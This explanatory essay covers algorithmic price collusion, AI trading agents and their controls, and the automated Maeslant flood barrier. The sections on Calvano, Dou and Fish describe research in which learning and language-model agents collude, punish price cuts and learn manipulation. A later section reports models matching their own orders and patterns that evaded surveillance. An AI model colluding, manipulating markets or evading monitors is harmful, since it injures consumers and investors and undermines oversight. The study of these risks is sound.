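High prices alone don't prove collusion, as Struski and colleagues warned about language models. Economists usually call high prices collusion only if sellers maintain them by rewarding each other for charging them and punishing price cuts. Calvano and colleagues therefore waited until the prices had settled, forced one program to cut its price for a single period, and watched how the other responded.

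The other program retaliated. When both had settled on 1.78, for example, it cut its own price by about 13% in the next period, to roughly 1.54, almost regardless of the size of the forced cut. The two then raised their prices gradually, and the punishment usually ended after five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the discounted profit of the program made to cut its price by 3–4% on average, and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

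After a small forced price cut, both programs cut prices further in the next period before prices recovered. This makes sense as punishment, since a system drifting back to its resting point would not make the further cut. Short-sighted sellers priced close to the competitive level, which supports this reading because punishment can't deter a seller that gives little weight to future losses. Programs without memory, which can't punish, also priced close to that level.

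### Learning traders in a securities market

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) applies the idea to a financial market. Its Q-learning programs play speculators with private information about an asset's value. A speculator who trades heavily on this information pushes the price towards the true value, which leaves less profit for all the speculators. A cartel would trade more cautiously and earn more in the long run. The simulated market also has a market maker, investors who don't respond to information, and "noise traders", who buy and sell for unrelated reasons.

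Goldstein (2026) explains in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* that the programs earned cartel-like profits when noise was low and when it was high, but not in between. When noise is low, the price shows whether somebody has traded too heavily. The programs learned to hold back because the others traded aggressively once the price passed a certain threshold, a response much like the price war between Calvano's sellers.

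When there is a lot of noise, the programs can infer too little from the price for punishment to work, and the high profits come from a shared learning error that Goldstein calls "artificial stupidity". Suppose a large order gains $50 or loses $40 with equal probability, while a small order gains $5 or loses $1. The large order earns more on average, $5 compared with $2. But a few early losses can push its Q-value below that of the small order, and the program then rarely tries it again. If the program had overestimated the large order, it would have kept placing it and corrected the estimate. An underestimate can last, so all the speculators may end up trading too cautiously, each because of its own error.

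Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, whereas Dou and colleagues themselves say there was no agreement, communication or intent. The dispute is partly about the word, since the economists' definition of collusion covers the punishment strategy but not the shared error. The distinction matters less to other investors, because in both cases the market is less liquid and prices contain less information.

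How long the high profits would last depends partly on whether the programs are just too cautious or punish rivals that trade more. A firm with a better learning method could profit from overly cautious rivals by trading more, and nobody would retaliate. It would gain much less against programs that punish.

In a follow-up study, the same team gave the programs some ability to plan ahead. When the asset's true value rose, the programs bought together and pushed the price above it. They then sold to traders who follow price trends, and the price fell back. Human traders would normally need to coordinate such a scheme, but these programs learned it.

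Goldstein argues that doubts about whether laboratory results hold in the real world are unlikely to apply to these programs, because they can't tell an experiment from a real market. This seems too strong. Although the program may be the same in both places, real markets have many more kinds of traders, and new ones can enter when profits are high. In 2026, Goldstein still described both studies as working papers.

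### Language models that set prices

A firm that uses Q-learning has to train the program for its own market, whereas a language model can set prices as soon as someone describes the task. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) describes a market like Calvano's in which each seller left its prices to a separate language-model agent. Each agent was told in everyday words to seek long-term profit, with no mention of collusion, retaliation or price wars. The agents weren't told that their competitor was a program, and they could communicate only through their prices. Prices quickly settled well above the competitive level.

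Small differences in the wording of the instructions had a large effect. One version repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, and another stated that a lower price could increase sales. Prices were too high with both, but the first version brought profits close to a monopolist's. A manager could easily write either version without thinking of competition law, and a regulator who read it would see nothing wrong.

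The models wrote out their reasoning before setting a price, and agents with the first version wrote more about avoiding price wars. To test whether this reasoning affected the price, Fish and colleagues returned to an earlier point in a session and replaced the agent's text with a passage from another session that warned of a price war. The agent then set a substantially higher price. This is good evidence that such reasoning can raise prices, though other causes may also contribute.

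In the August 2026 version of the study, the results also held for a newer model, GPT-5.2, and when the sellers used different kinds of pricing agents. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents in a simulated market chose how much of several goods to supply, and they instead divided the market between them. If human managers agreed to do this, it would be a classic cartel offence. But firms may also specialise for ordinary reasons, such as lower costs, so a divided market is weaker evidence of collusion than rivals punishing a price cut.

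### Slow learners, identical programs and fragile results

The most common objection to the Q-learning studies is that learning takes too long. In a typical setting, Calvano's programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which would take 97 years for a shop that changed its price every hour. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge the problem but report that prices started to rise much earlier. A firm could also train its program in a simulation before using it, although the simulated rival would have to resemble the real one. The objection is weaker for trading agents, because 850,000 periods take about 36 trading days at one decision a second. The objection hardly applies to language models, which need no additional training.

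Critics also point out that most experiments pair a program with a copy of itself, and that a smarter competitor could exploit it. Once Calvano's programs had finished learning, there was little left to exploit, since even a program whose strategy wasn't the best reply to its rival's would usually have gained less than 0.5% by switching to the best reply. But that applies to a program facing the rival it learned with, and Calvano and colleagues leave open whether a competitor could exploit a program while it is still learning.

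The evidence on mixed markets is less clear for language models. Fish and colleagues still found high prices with different agents, but *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* reports experiments in which prices fell when sellers differed in patience or access to data, and when there were more sellers. The findings are compatible, because some differences between sellers may matter more than others. High prices seem most likely where a few similar firms use similar agents and can see each other's prices immediately, as in many online markets.

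Evidence from real markets is scarce because firms seldom disclose their software. The best study so far is by Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024), who examined German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. They didn't know which stations had bought it, so they inferred this from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted the software. Stations without a nearby competitor had no such increase. If the software had merely been better at predicting demand, those stations should have gained too.

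This pattern fits learned collusion but doesn't prove it, because the researchers couldn't inspect the programs. Two programs with simple price-matching rules, for example, might have had the same effect without learning anything. Fish and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Adams and colleagues, in which firms that adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster than other firms. The comparison between petrol stations is more convincing, because firms that adopt AI pricing may differ from the rest in other ways.

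### Spoofing without a spoofer

Under the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law of 2010, an order counts as spoofing only if the trader placed it intending to cancel it before it traded. This requirement protects market makers, who legitimately cancel most of their orders when prices change. When a trader uses a program, as Navinder Sarao did on the day of the Flash Crash, investigators can look for intent in how someone designed the software.

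A trading agent that learns only from its profits could learn that share prices fall after it places and cancels several large sell orders, and start doing this before it buys. Suppose its programmer specified only profit as the goal and never thought of spoofing. The agent's Q-table would assign a high value to the sequence but contain no intention to deceive. A prosecutor would have to prove that a person intended to deceive, and perhaps nobody did.

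Wellman's team has reproduced spoofing in a simulated market, where it worked against traders that learn from the order book. The team itself designed the spoofing agent, and in 2016 Wellman listed as an open question whether a program could learn manipulation automatically. The follow-up by Dou and colleagues suggests that it can, at least for pushing up prices in a simulation.

Intent is easier to show if staff recognise what the agent is doing and leave it running, because a court could infer that they wanted the result. US futures law also has a broader ban on manipulation that covers recklessness, which might apply to a firm that ignored clear warnings. As with the programmer's knowledge in contract law, though, a firm that never checks what its agent is doing may be in a better legal position than one that does.

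The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which has applied since 2016, mostly avoids this problem because the regulator doesn't have to prove intent. It prohibits orders and trades that give, or are likely to give, misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or that fix the price at an artificial level. A trader can generally escape liability by showing that they had legitimate reasons and followed a market practice that the regulator accepts. Intent still matters for criminal penalties, which a separate EU directive requires only for serious, deliberate manipulation.

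Neither approach deals well with collusion that programs learn separately, as a comparison with competition law shows:

| Rule | What the authority has to prove | Conduct an agent learned and nobody intended |
|---|---|---|
| US ban on spoofing | Intent to cancel the order before it trades | Probably not covered |
| EU Market Abuse Regulation | Misleading signals or an artificial price, actual or likely | Covered |
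| US Sherman Act, section 1 | An agreement that restrains trade | Not covered without an agreement |
| EU competition law, article 101 | An agreement or a "concerted practice" between firms | Probably not covered |

The EU's market-abuse rule would probably apply to the planning programs that pushed the price above the asset's value. It would be harder to apply to the speculators that earned cartel-like profits by trading cautiously, because an order that a trader doesn't place sends no false signal. Goldstein concludes that regulators may have to stop relying on evidence of communication or intent when the traders are programs.

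A firm may break an effects-based rule without being at fault. This seems acceptable for manipulation, because the firm chose to use the agent, keeps the agent's profits and can examine its orders, while other traders can do nothing to prevent the harm. It is harder to justify for high prices, because regulators can't easily tell what the competitive price would have been, and a seller that sets a high price independently has done nothing illegal.

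### Laws on pricing algorithms that rivals share

Lawmakers have so far concentrated on cases where competitors use the same pricing service. The best-known provider of such a service is RealPage, whose software recommends rents to many US landlords. The US Justice Department sued the company in 2024, alleging that it used landlords' confidential data to help them align their rents. In a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage didn't admit wrongdoing but agreed not to use competitors' non-public data when it calculates a rent, and to train its models on such data only if they are at least 12 months old.

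Competitors' use of the same pricing program isn't illegal in itself. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, decided in August 2025, a federal appeals court rejected a claim against hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that had licensed the same pricing software. The software didn't pass one hotel's confidential data to another, and on appeal the guests who had sued no longer claimed that the hotels had agreed among themselves to use it. The court held that the separate licences did not restrain trade.

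Two states passed laws in October 2025. New York's, which covers only housing, prohibits landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the advice of software that collects and analyses data from several landlords to coordinate their prices. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, applies to all industries. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as a method that two or more parties use and that relies on competitors' data to influence prices. The law bars firms from using one as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade and from coercing others to adopt its recommendations. It also makes it easier for plaintiffs to get a conspiracy claim past the first stage of a lawsuit.

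Calvano's two sellers would probably fall outside these laws, because each had its own program. Two shops that separately used the same language model and gave it each other's public prices might meet California's definition. But they would break California's law only if there were also a conspiracy or coercion, and the experiments by Fish and colleagues involved neither.

US prosecutors have signalled that they won't accept ignorance as an excuse. "'The model did it' is not compliance," Daniel Glad of the Justice Department said in 2026, in remarks that Fish and colleagues quote. A firm can at least examine its own agent by repeating Calvano's test, in which a simulated rival cuts its price and the firm observes how the agent responds. Matching the cut is ordinary competition, but an agent that undercuts the rival for a few periods and then leads the price back up may have learned to punish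 price cuts. The firm could then change the agent's instructions or limits before using it, and would find it hard to claim later that it hadn't known about the behaviour.

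## Language-model agents trading for private customers

Most of the trading agents in the earlier cases belonged to funds, brokers and market makers, which employ programmers and must follow rules on testing and limits. In 2026, several US brokers opened their systems to private customers' language-model agents. A customer writes an instruction in ordinary words, and a model such as Claude or ChatGPT works out which orders to send.

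### What Robinhood lets an agent do

When Robinhood (2026) launched its Agentic Trading service on 27 May, customers had to supply their own agent. They connect it through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets language models use outside services. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, the customer opens a separate account for the agent and decides how much money to put in. One person can have up to ten self-directed individual accounts, including the agent's.

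Customers can now also build an agent inside Robinhood's app. Finder, a comparison site that earns money from featured partners, lists what agents could trade in November 2026. Together with Robinhood's own pages, this gives the following permissions for an outside agent:

| Action | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| Read positions, balances and order history in all of the customer's Robinhood accounts | Yes |
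| Place orders in the agent's own account | Yes |
| Place orders in the customer's other accounts | No |
| Buy shares, options and cryptocurrency | Yes |
| Place an order that combines several options | No |
| Transfer or lend cryptocurrency | No |
| Trade futures | Not yet |

Customers can require the agent to ask before each trade. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* describes these approvals as on by default, but Finder reports that not everyone with an outside agent has access to them yet. The agent only recommends trades when approvals are on; otherwise it trades without asking and the customer gets a notification of each trade. The customer can disconnect the agent with one tap, though by then it may have made several more trades.

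Robinhood plans to let agents trade continuously or on a schedule. Its employees have tested an in-app agent under an *AI Agent Agreement*, which isn't the customer contract but gives an idea of how such a schedule might work. Testers could have the agent run a task as often as every minute. Pausing the agent prevented new orders but didn't cancel those it had already sent. The EU's "kill functionality" for trading firms instead cancels orders already sent.

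The service has grown quickly from a small base. The Information reported more than 70,000 agent accounts in early July. Finder gives a later figure of about 200,000 customers, who had traded more than $1.6 billion, or roughly $8,000 each. Robinhood had 28.7 million funded customers at the end of September, according to Sci-Tech Today's *Robinhood Q3 2026 Earnings*, so about 0.7% of them had opened an account for an agent.

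Webull also lets customers connect an outside agent, which can trade futures as well, while Public and SoFi keep the AI inside their own apps. Crowdfund Insider's *A New Era of Trading* lists eToro as another broker with related services.

### From an instruction to an order

One of Robinhood's sample instructions is to buy $100 of a share with the symbol ROAR every time its price falls by at least 2% in a day. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists the tools that an agent could call in June 2026, when the service covered only shares. Suppose ROAR closed at $50.00 yesterday and now trades at $48.90. The agent might proceed like this:

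| Tool | Result | What the model can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Get quotes | $48.90 now, $50.00 at the last close | The price is down 2.2%, so the condition holds |
| Get portfolio | $2,000 available | The account can pay |
| Check tradability | Fractions of a share allowed | $100 buys about 2.04 shares |
| Review order | A simulated order with any warnings | Whether to go ahead |
| Place order | The order goes to Robinhood | The task is done for now |

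A warning that only the model reads is advice rather than a pre-trade limit, because the model may decide to ignore it.

Even this simple instruction leaves unclear whether the agent should buy again if ROAR is still down 2.2% a minute later. The customer probably meant one purchase for each fall. An agent that checked every minute and took the words literally could place 390 orders in a normal trading day and spend $39,000. With $2,000 in the account, it would run out of money after 20 orders.

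The account balance is the most dependable control in Robinhood's design because the model can't reinterpret it. Borrowing weakens this control. The agreement for employees let them open the agent's account with margin (money borrowed from the broker) and warned that they could then lose more than they had invested.

Another sample instruction is for the agent to read news and industry reports and build a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain. Because no formula connects a news report to an order, the model has to select the relevant reports and qualifying companies and set the size of each purchase. Researchers have published designs that divide this work among several model-based agents. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) describes systems in which agents acting as analysts, researchers, a manager and a trader process the market data together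 and produce the order.

### Fifteen designs without an independent halt

Wang and Saxena rated 15 published designs using a method they call FARSIGHT, which partly assesses whether a design can foresee a crash, react to it, contain the losses and recover. Twelve designs earned no credit on at least one of these four points. None of the papers describes a rule in ordinary code that freezes orders without waiting for the language model's output.

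Such a halt is useful because a language model takes time to respond and may respond badly. If four roles run one after another and take five seconds each, the agent reacts after 20 seconds, whereas the E-mini future fell 1.7% in 15 seconds during the Flash Crash.

Wang and Saxena also examined the code that came with seven of the designs. None of the seven had code outside the model to enforce a position limit or a stop-loss, a rule that sells a holding once its loss reaches a set size. Four lacked a component that their paper or documentation described. For example, the code for QuantAgent did not include its risk agent.

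None of the seven releases could carry out an order, so they couldn't lose anyone's money until a developer connected them to a broker. The risk is that developers will copy a design, add order placement and forget the limits. One of the designs has more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so this seems likely to happen somewhere.

FARSIGHT's finer ratings also depend heavily on judgement. Ratings based on the papers matched those based on the code in only 39 of 63 cases, and a language model's ratings of the same designs differed from the human experts' on 53% of the points. The finding about missing halts is firmer, because anyone can check whether a paper describes a halt.

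To estimate how much the missing controls might cost investors, Wang and Saxena first tested how GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash managed a single holding. They then simulated a market with hundreds of agents that made decisions in the same way as these models. In a crash about the size of the one in 2010, the simulated price had fallen 9.2% at its lowest point. It fell 17.3% when the market also contained 400 agents running a model that sells when prices fall.

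This cascade did not require any of the agents to malfunction. Automatic halts and hard loss limits outside the model removed the additional fall, and this result held in 15 variations of the simulation.

The type of limit probably matters a great deal. A limit that rejects further sell orders reduces selling, whereas a stop-loss protects one customer by sending a sell order. If thousands of customers set stop-losses at the same level, their orders add to the fall in price. The futures exchange's five-second pause in 2010 was meant to interrupt this kind of chain, in which falling prices trigger more sales. A broker that adds stop-losses to every agent's account should also control how quickly the agents can sell as a group.

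### Why similar models sell together

Private investors can panic at the same time, but their decisions usually vary because they read different news at different hours and draw different conclusions. The decisions of agents that share a model, a news feed and similar instructions are likely to vary less.

Suppose 400 agents each hold 100 shares, and each has a 10% chance of selling after a piece of bad news. If they decide independently, about 40 of them will sell, and the number will hardly ever exceed 60. In the extreme case where they all make the same decision, there is a 10% chance that all 400 sell and a 90% chance that none do. The average number of sellers is the same, but when the agents do sell, they sell 40,000 shares at once instead of about 4,000.

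Real agents fall somewhere between these cases. Wang and Saxena cite a study of a prediction market, where people or programs bet on future events, in which ten language-model forecasters were worth only about 1.4 independent ones. A standard formula gives an idea of how closely related their errors must have been:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of forecasters and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. With ten forecasters, an effective number of 1.4 implies a correlation of about 0.68. At that correlation, even 400 forecasters would be equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones.

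Choosing another company's model helps less than one might expect, because researchers have found that errors are correlated across models too. Better models may not solve the problem either. Wang and Saxena also cite a simulation by Ross and colleagues in which language-model traders that read the same misleading commentary mispriced an asset together, and the more capable models acted more alike.

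In the FARSIGHT tests, all three models sold their whole holding after one invented headline with bad news. With 400 agents, that headline crashed the simulated market in every run, because each agent sold everything in a single order and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle. Limit Up-Limit Down, the US system of price bands, did not trigger a trading pause in any of the 300 headline runs, possibly because the burst of selling ended within the 15-second limit state.

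Private customers' agents appear to trade too little to cause another Flash Crash today. Their reported trading at Robinhood totalled $1.6 billion over several months, less than half of what one mutual fund sold in 20 minutes on 6 May 2010. A crash in a single, rarely traded share is more plausible. If 2,000 agents with the same model all buy shares in the same little-known supplier and later all try to sell, a few thousand dollars of waiting buy orders would not be enough to stop the price from falling sharply.

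### Agents that trade with themselves

A broker can use pre-trade limits to reject an agent's orders, or surveillance rules to flag suspect patterns in completed and cancelled orders. In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested both controls on two of Anthropic's models in a simulated order book. They ran 1,440 sessions with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 240 with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

Each session lasted 12 minutes. Once a minute, the model received the order book, its own waiting orders, its completed trades and the reasons for any rejections, and replied with new orders. In half the sessions, its task was to buy 40 lots (the market's unit of quantity) cheaply. In the other half, it was to act as a market maker while holding no more than 30 lots.

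Neither model triggered an alert in the buying task, although Haiku bought only about 60% of what it was supposed to. As market makers, both models sometimes traded with themselves. All the alerts in the study came from these self-trades.

A self-match can happen by accident. For example, an agent has a waiting order to sell at $10.02. The market rises, and the agent offers to buy at $10.04 without cancelling the old order. Its new order then buys from its old one. The agent has gained nothing and may have paid fees, and other traders see a trade in which nothing changed hands. Doing this deliberately to create false activity is wash trading, a form of market manipulation.

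The models had a list of their own pending orders, so they could have avoided the mistake. But the experimenters had switched off the models' reasoning step, and an agent that reasons before it answers might do better.

Nandi and colleagues compared sessions with and without conduct limits. One set of limits rejected self-matches, very large orders and orders at a third price level on the same side of the book. A stricter set also capped the total quantity waiting on each side. The table shows the market-making results. Completed trades are the average number of lots the model both bought and sold.

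| Model and instructions | Self-matching sessions without limits | Completed trades without limits | Completed trades with the stricter limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, task only | 10 of 30 | 22.9 | 18.1 |
| Sonnet, with reminder | 2 of 30 | 20.4 | 18.7 |
| Haiku, task only | 2 of 120 | 13.3 | 14.0 |
| Haiku, with reminder | 1 of 120 | 10.9 | 10.5 |

Both sets of limits removed every self-match by rejecting any order that would cause one, so the result doesn't show that the models became more careful. A broker that counts only alerts could conclude that an agent is behaving well when the limits are blocking its bad orders.

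Nandi and colleagues compared matched sessions under both versions of the instructions and found that Sonnet completed about 15% fewer trades under the stricter limits. Most of that loss probably had nothing to do with self-matching. Of Sonnet's 89 rejected orders, 63 broke the rule against a third price level, 16 would have matched the agent's own orders, and 9 exceeded the cap on total quantity. A broker that rejected only the self-matching orders might have removed all the alerts with a much smaller loss of trades, although Nandi and colleagues didn't test that check alone.

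The reminder was one sentence about proper conduct, added to the instructions. With it, Sonnet matched its own orders in two sessions instead of ten, with no detectable loss of completed trades. Haiku rarely made this mistake even without the reminder, and with it completed about a fifth fewer trades, with no detectable benefit. A reminder therefore has to be tested on each model, and it can't replace a limit, because Sonnet still sometimes matched its own orders.

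Nandi and colleagues also found that some trading patterns could evade their surveillance rules.

### An audit by the agents' maker

*The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (Naja, Odtallah and colleagues, 2026) followed agents over months of changing prices, which neither of these experiments did. It examined 2,627 positions that four cryptocurrency agents closed between 12 February and 27 August 2026. The researchers work for Hygentra, which makes the agents and wants to sell such services to investors and brokers. About 18% of the positions involved real orders on the Hyperliquid exchange, and the rest were simulated at live market prices.

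Before opening a position, the model chose the asset, the direction, a profit target and a stop (the price at which to accept a loss). Separate software then opened and closed the position. Each agent could hold at most five positions at once.

Hygentra's agents mostly kept to these rules. Losses within the declared stops made up 97.5% of all the money lost, measured as a percentage return on each trade, and 23 of 24 runs stayed within the position limit. The agents also didn't take bigger risks after losing, as people often do. Following the rules didn't guarantee a profit, however:

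| Agent's strategy | Closed positions | Positions won | Needed to break even | Average return per position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 178 | 55.1% | 46.1% | +0.836% |
| Trend-following | 593 | 50.8% | 48.1% | +0.062% |
| Breakout | 349 | 42.7% | 41.8% | +0.028% |
| Momentum | 1,507 | 42.5% | 44.7% | −0.043% |

The break-even figure follows from the average win and the average loss:

break-even share = average loss / (average win + average loss)

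The momentum agent gained 1.14% on an average win and lost 0.92% on an average loss, so it had to win 0.92 / (1.14 + 0.92) = 44.7% of the time to break even. It won only 42.5% of the time, so an investor who chose it for its discipline alone would have lost money.

The audit is stronger evidence for the software around the model than for the model itself. The software executed the stops, so the model could not delay them to wait for a recovery. From 13 to 25 August, however, a configuration setting disabled the automatic stops and profit targets, which shows that somebody has to check that such limits are switched on.

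Naja and colleagues published the trade records so others can repeat their calculations. This reduces the concern about a company auditing its own product, but outsiders still can't tell how these four agents would have behaved without the controls, because the audit doesn't include that comparison.

All three studies are preprints, released before formal peer review, and they share the weaknesses of simulation. Simulated orders can't attract real buyers looking for low prices, and the depth of Wang and Saxena's simulated crash depends on how many agents they placed in the market and how the other simulated traders reacted. Hygentra's simulated trades didn't affect real prices, whereas a large real order might have filled at a worse price or not at all. None of the studies can show how often Robinhood customers' agents misread instructions, match their own orders or sell together, because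 that would require the orders and instructions from real accounts.

### Who bears a customer's loss

Public authorities have so far focused on the danger to the market. In mid-2026 the Bank of England warned that autonomous AI agents could trigger a market meltdown, according to Wang and Saxena. In June, Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, 13 questions, some of them about "correlated trading decisions" and "herding behavior". Finder adds that Bill Foster and Brad Sherman led the group, which wanted answers by 31 July.

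In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA, the US brokers' self-regulator, named agents that act without human validation as an emerging risk that its members have to manage, according to Finder. Many financial firms may not be ready to do so. Wang and Saxena cite a Wolters Kluwer survey in which 72% of US banks lacked kill switches or failure-reporting procedures for their AI models.

The brokers' position on losses is much clearer. Robinhood tells customers that all investment decisions are theirs, even when an agent places the order, and that they assume all the risk. It also says that it doesn't supervise, monitor or audit third-party agents. The employee agreement also makes the tester responsible for wash trading and other manipulation by the agent, whether or not the tester intended it. A tester whose agent made Sonnet's mistake could therefore be held responsible for a pattern of trades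 that nobody planned.

Investment firms in the EU are also responsible for trading programs they buy, but they can test them and add their own limits. A private customer can choose the model, the instructions, the amount of money and whether to approve each trade, but can neither make the broker reject self-matching orders nor prevent hundreds of other agents from selling the same share.

Customers can reasonably bear the loss when an agent buys a share that later falls, as they would if they had picked it themselves. The case for making them bear it is weaker when a broker's computer could recognise the error before the order reached the market, such as an order that would trade against the customer's own or the same $100 purchase every minute. The US market access rule already requires brokers to block apparent duplicates among orders sent to an exchange, whether a person or software wrote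 them. When a customer disputes how an agent interpreted an instruction, Robinhood's support staff can compare the instruction with what the agent did, according to Finder, but Robinhood's published terms still leave the loss with the customer.

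## A flood barrier that decides for itself: the Maeslant Barrier

The Maeslant Barrier protects Rotterdam from North Sea storm surges. It has two floating gates, which normally rest in docks on either side of the New Waterway, the shipping route between the port and the sea. Each gate is 210 metres wide and 22 metres high and turns on a steel arm as large as the Eiffel Tower. In a severe storm the gates float out into the waterway and sink to the bottom. More than 1.5 million people live in the area behind them.

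A computer system called BOS, from the Dutch for "decision and support system", decides when to close the barrier, which dates from 1997. BOS is a monitoring agent that orders the remedial action without anyone's approval. Its designers had to rule out errors beforehand as far as they could, because a flood can't be reversed the way exchanges cancelled the worst trades after the Flash Crash.

### From a forecast to a closed waterway

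Goorden, van de Mortel-Fronczak and colleagues explain in *Lessons learned in the application of formal methods* that BOS collects readings from weather and water stations, monitors the barrier's condition and runs flood simulations to forecast the water level. BOS closes the barrier if the forecast exceeds 3.00 metres at Rotterdam or 2.90 metres at Dordrecht, a city further inland, according to the web page *Maeslant Barrier* by Rijkswaterstaat, the government agency that runs the barrier. These heights are above NAP, the Dutch reference level, which is roughly the average level of the North Sea.

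The critical level for Rotterdam's flood defences is 3.60 metres, according to *Optimizing Storm Surge Barrier Performance*, a doctoral thesis from Delft (Mooyaart, 2025). The 60-centimetre margin above 3.00 metres allows for forecasting errors, for wind that pushes up the water behind the barrier, and for the rivers, which keep flowing into the closed-off area.

According to *Storm Surge Clusters, Multi-Peak Storms and Their Effect* (Bakker, Rovers and Mooyaart, 2025), the barrier normally closes when the water beside it passes 2.00 metres. If the Rhine carries more than 6,000 cubic metres a second, the barrier closes earlier, around low tide, to leave more room behind it for river water.

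BOS doesn't operate any pumps or doors. It sends commands to a control system called BesW, which has one installation on each bank. BesW in turn instructs BesL, the controller of the machine that pushes the gate out of its dock. A closure goes roughly like this:

1. BOS calls the staff, warns the port and later asks it to stop shipping.
2. BesW fills the docks with water until the gates float.
3. BesW opens the dock doors.
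4. BesL moves the gates into the waterway.
5. BesW lets water into the gates, and they sink.
6. When the water is equally high on both sides after the storm, BesW pumps the gates empty, and they float back to their docks.

After each command, BOS waits for a report that the step is complete before sending the next, as a technician explains in *Eerste daadwerkelijke sluiting Maeslantkering goed verlopen* (2007), an article in the Dutch water magazine H2O. This prevents the machine from pushing a gate against a closed dock door. A faulty sensor can make this report wrong, so BesW treats a dock door as open only when at least two switches indicate that it is.

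### What the staff may do

Staff are always present when the barrier may have to close. In November 2007, during its first closure in a storm, almost 20 people were on duty in three teams, for hydraulics, technical systems and decisions. BOS calls staff in at a level of 2.60 metres for Rotterdam, well before it would close the gates.

BOS doesn't need permission from the human operators to close the barrier. According to *Stormvloedrapport SR101*, the official report on the storm of December 2023 (Zijderveld, Netel and colleagues, 2024), the operators supervise the closure and intervene if BOS breaks down or seems about to make a wrong decision. They can switch to manual control because BesW also accepts their commands.

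The staff need to be able to open and close the gates themselves, as well as stop BOS. A trading firm can usually limit its losses by stopping its agent, but stopping BOS leaves the gates where they are. The sea comes in if they are open, and the rivers slowly fill the area behind them if they are closed.

They also have much more time than Knight Capital's staff had. In December 2023 the full team was in place about 17 hours before the gates moved, which was long enough to check the decision to close against a second forecast. During a closure, once the gates are afloat, the team may have only minutes.

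### The case for leaving people out

The contractor had to ensure that fewer than one in 1,000 closures failed. Its 1989 design used a fully automatic procedure because the barrier's designers concluded that human decisions in critical situations would make the barrier less reliable.

A program applies the same rule every time, whereas a human operator would be strongly tempted to wait for one more forecast. Storms that require a closure are so rare that an operator might face only one or two in a career. The decision may come at night, based on a forecast that is still changing, and an operator who stops all traffic to one of the world's largest ports unnecessarily will have to explain it the next day.

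A supplier has claimed that people get such decisions wrong about once in 1,000 times. The origin of this figure is unclear, and it is easily confused with the design limit of one in 1,000, which covers every cause of a failure to close. If the claim is right, human error alone would reach that limit, leaving no margin for other causes such as broken pumps. Goorden and colleagues also give a limit of one in 100,000 for wrongly failing to close or open, presumably for the control system alone, and at the claimed rate a person would exceed it a hundredfold. But the supplier's figure is weak support for the argument, because no single error rate can describe both a team with 17 hours to think and an operator with one minute.

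The two possible errors have very different consequences. If the gates stay open in a storm that exceeds the critical level, the dikes may fail and a large urban area may flood. A needless closure stops shipping for the night and can damage the barrier, because the gates sometimes oscillate in ways that engineers don't fully understand and land hard on the bottom. Bakker and colleagues warn that repairs may take several weeks or even a year, and Rotterdam could be less protected from storms during that time.

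The closing level balances these errors. Mooyaart assumes that forecasts are typically off by about 20 centimetres. If the errors follow a normal distribution and BOS acts on a single forecast, the chances are:

| Closing level | Needless closure when the water would reach 2.80 m | No closure when the water will reach 3.60 m |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 m | 16% | 0.1% |
| 3.20 m | 2% | 2% |

Raising the level by 20 centimetres would spare the port most of these needless closures, but the barrier would fail to close for about one dangerous storm in 44 instead of one in 740. BOS updates its forecast as the storm approaches, so the real chances are probably lower, but the trade-off remains. People made this choice when they set the closing level, and automation only ensures that nobody makes it again during a storm.

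### How the engineers checked BOS

A Safety Integrity Level is a grade for how reliably an automatic safety function must work. The international standard IEC 61508 defines four levels. For functions that are rarely needed, they correspond to these probabilities:

| Level | Chance of a dangerous failure each time the function is needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
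| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

BOS has level 4. Testing can't confirm such a low failure rate because it would take hundreds of thousands of closures, so the standard also requires stricter development methods at higher levels. The level applies only to BOS, not to the whole barrier, so a correct command from BOS can still have no effect if the pump doesn't start.

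One method was to describe the software in formal languages, which have a precise mathematical meaning. The developers used Z, which is based on set theory and logic, to specify BOS's data and operations. A Z description of "send a command" lists the conditions that must hold first, such as the command being on the permitted list, and defines what BOS then sends. The developers also used Promela to describe the order in which parts of the system act and exchange messages.

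Spin is a model checker for descriptions written in Promela. It explores every state that the model can reach, whereas an ordinary test tries only some of the possible cases. If a rule holds in every state, Spin has proved it for that model. If not, Spin lists the steps that lead to the violation.

Suppose a simple model of a dock has the commands "fill", "drain", "open door" and "close door", and the rule is that the door must never be open unless the dock is full. An engineer first allows "open door" only when the dock is full, but the checker finds the sequence fill, open door, drain, which leaves the door open and the dock empty. The engineer then allows "drain" only when the door is closed. Now the model can reach just three states, all of which obey the rule: empty with the door closed, full with the door closed, and full with the door open.

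The developers used Spin on the designs of three critical parts of BOS, which monitor its other parts, obtain measurements and control the gates. A program checked the grammar and data types of the Z specifications, and people checked the logical conditions by hand. Programmers then wrote the C++ code by hand, following these specifications.

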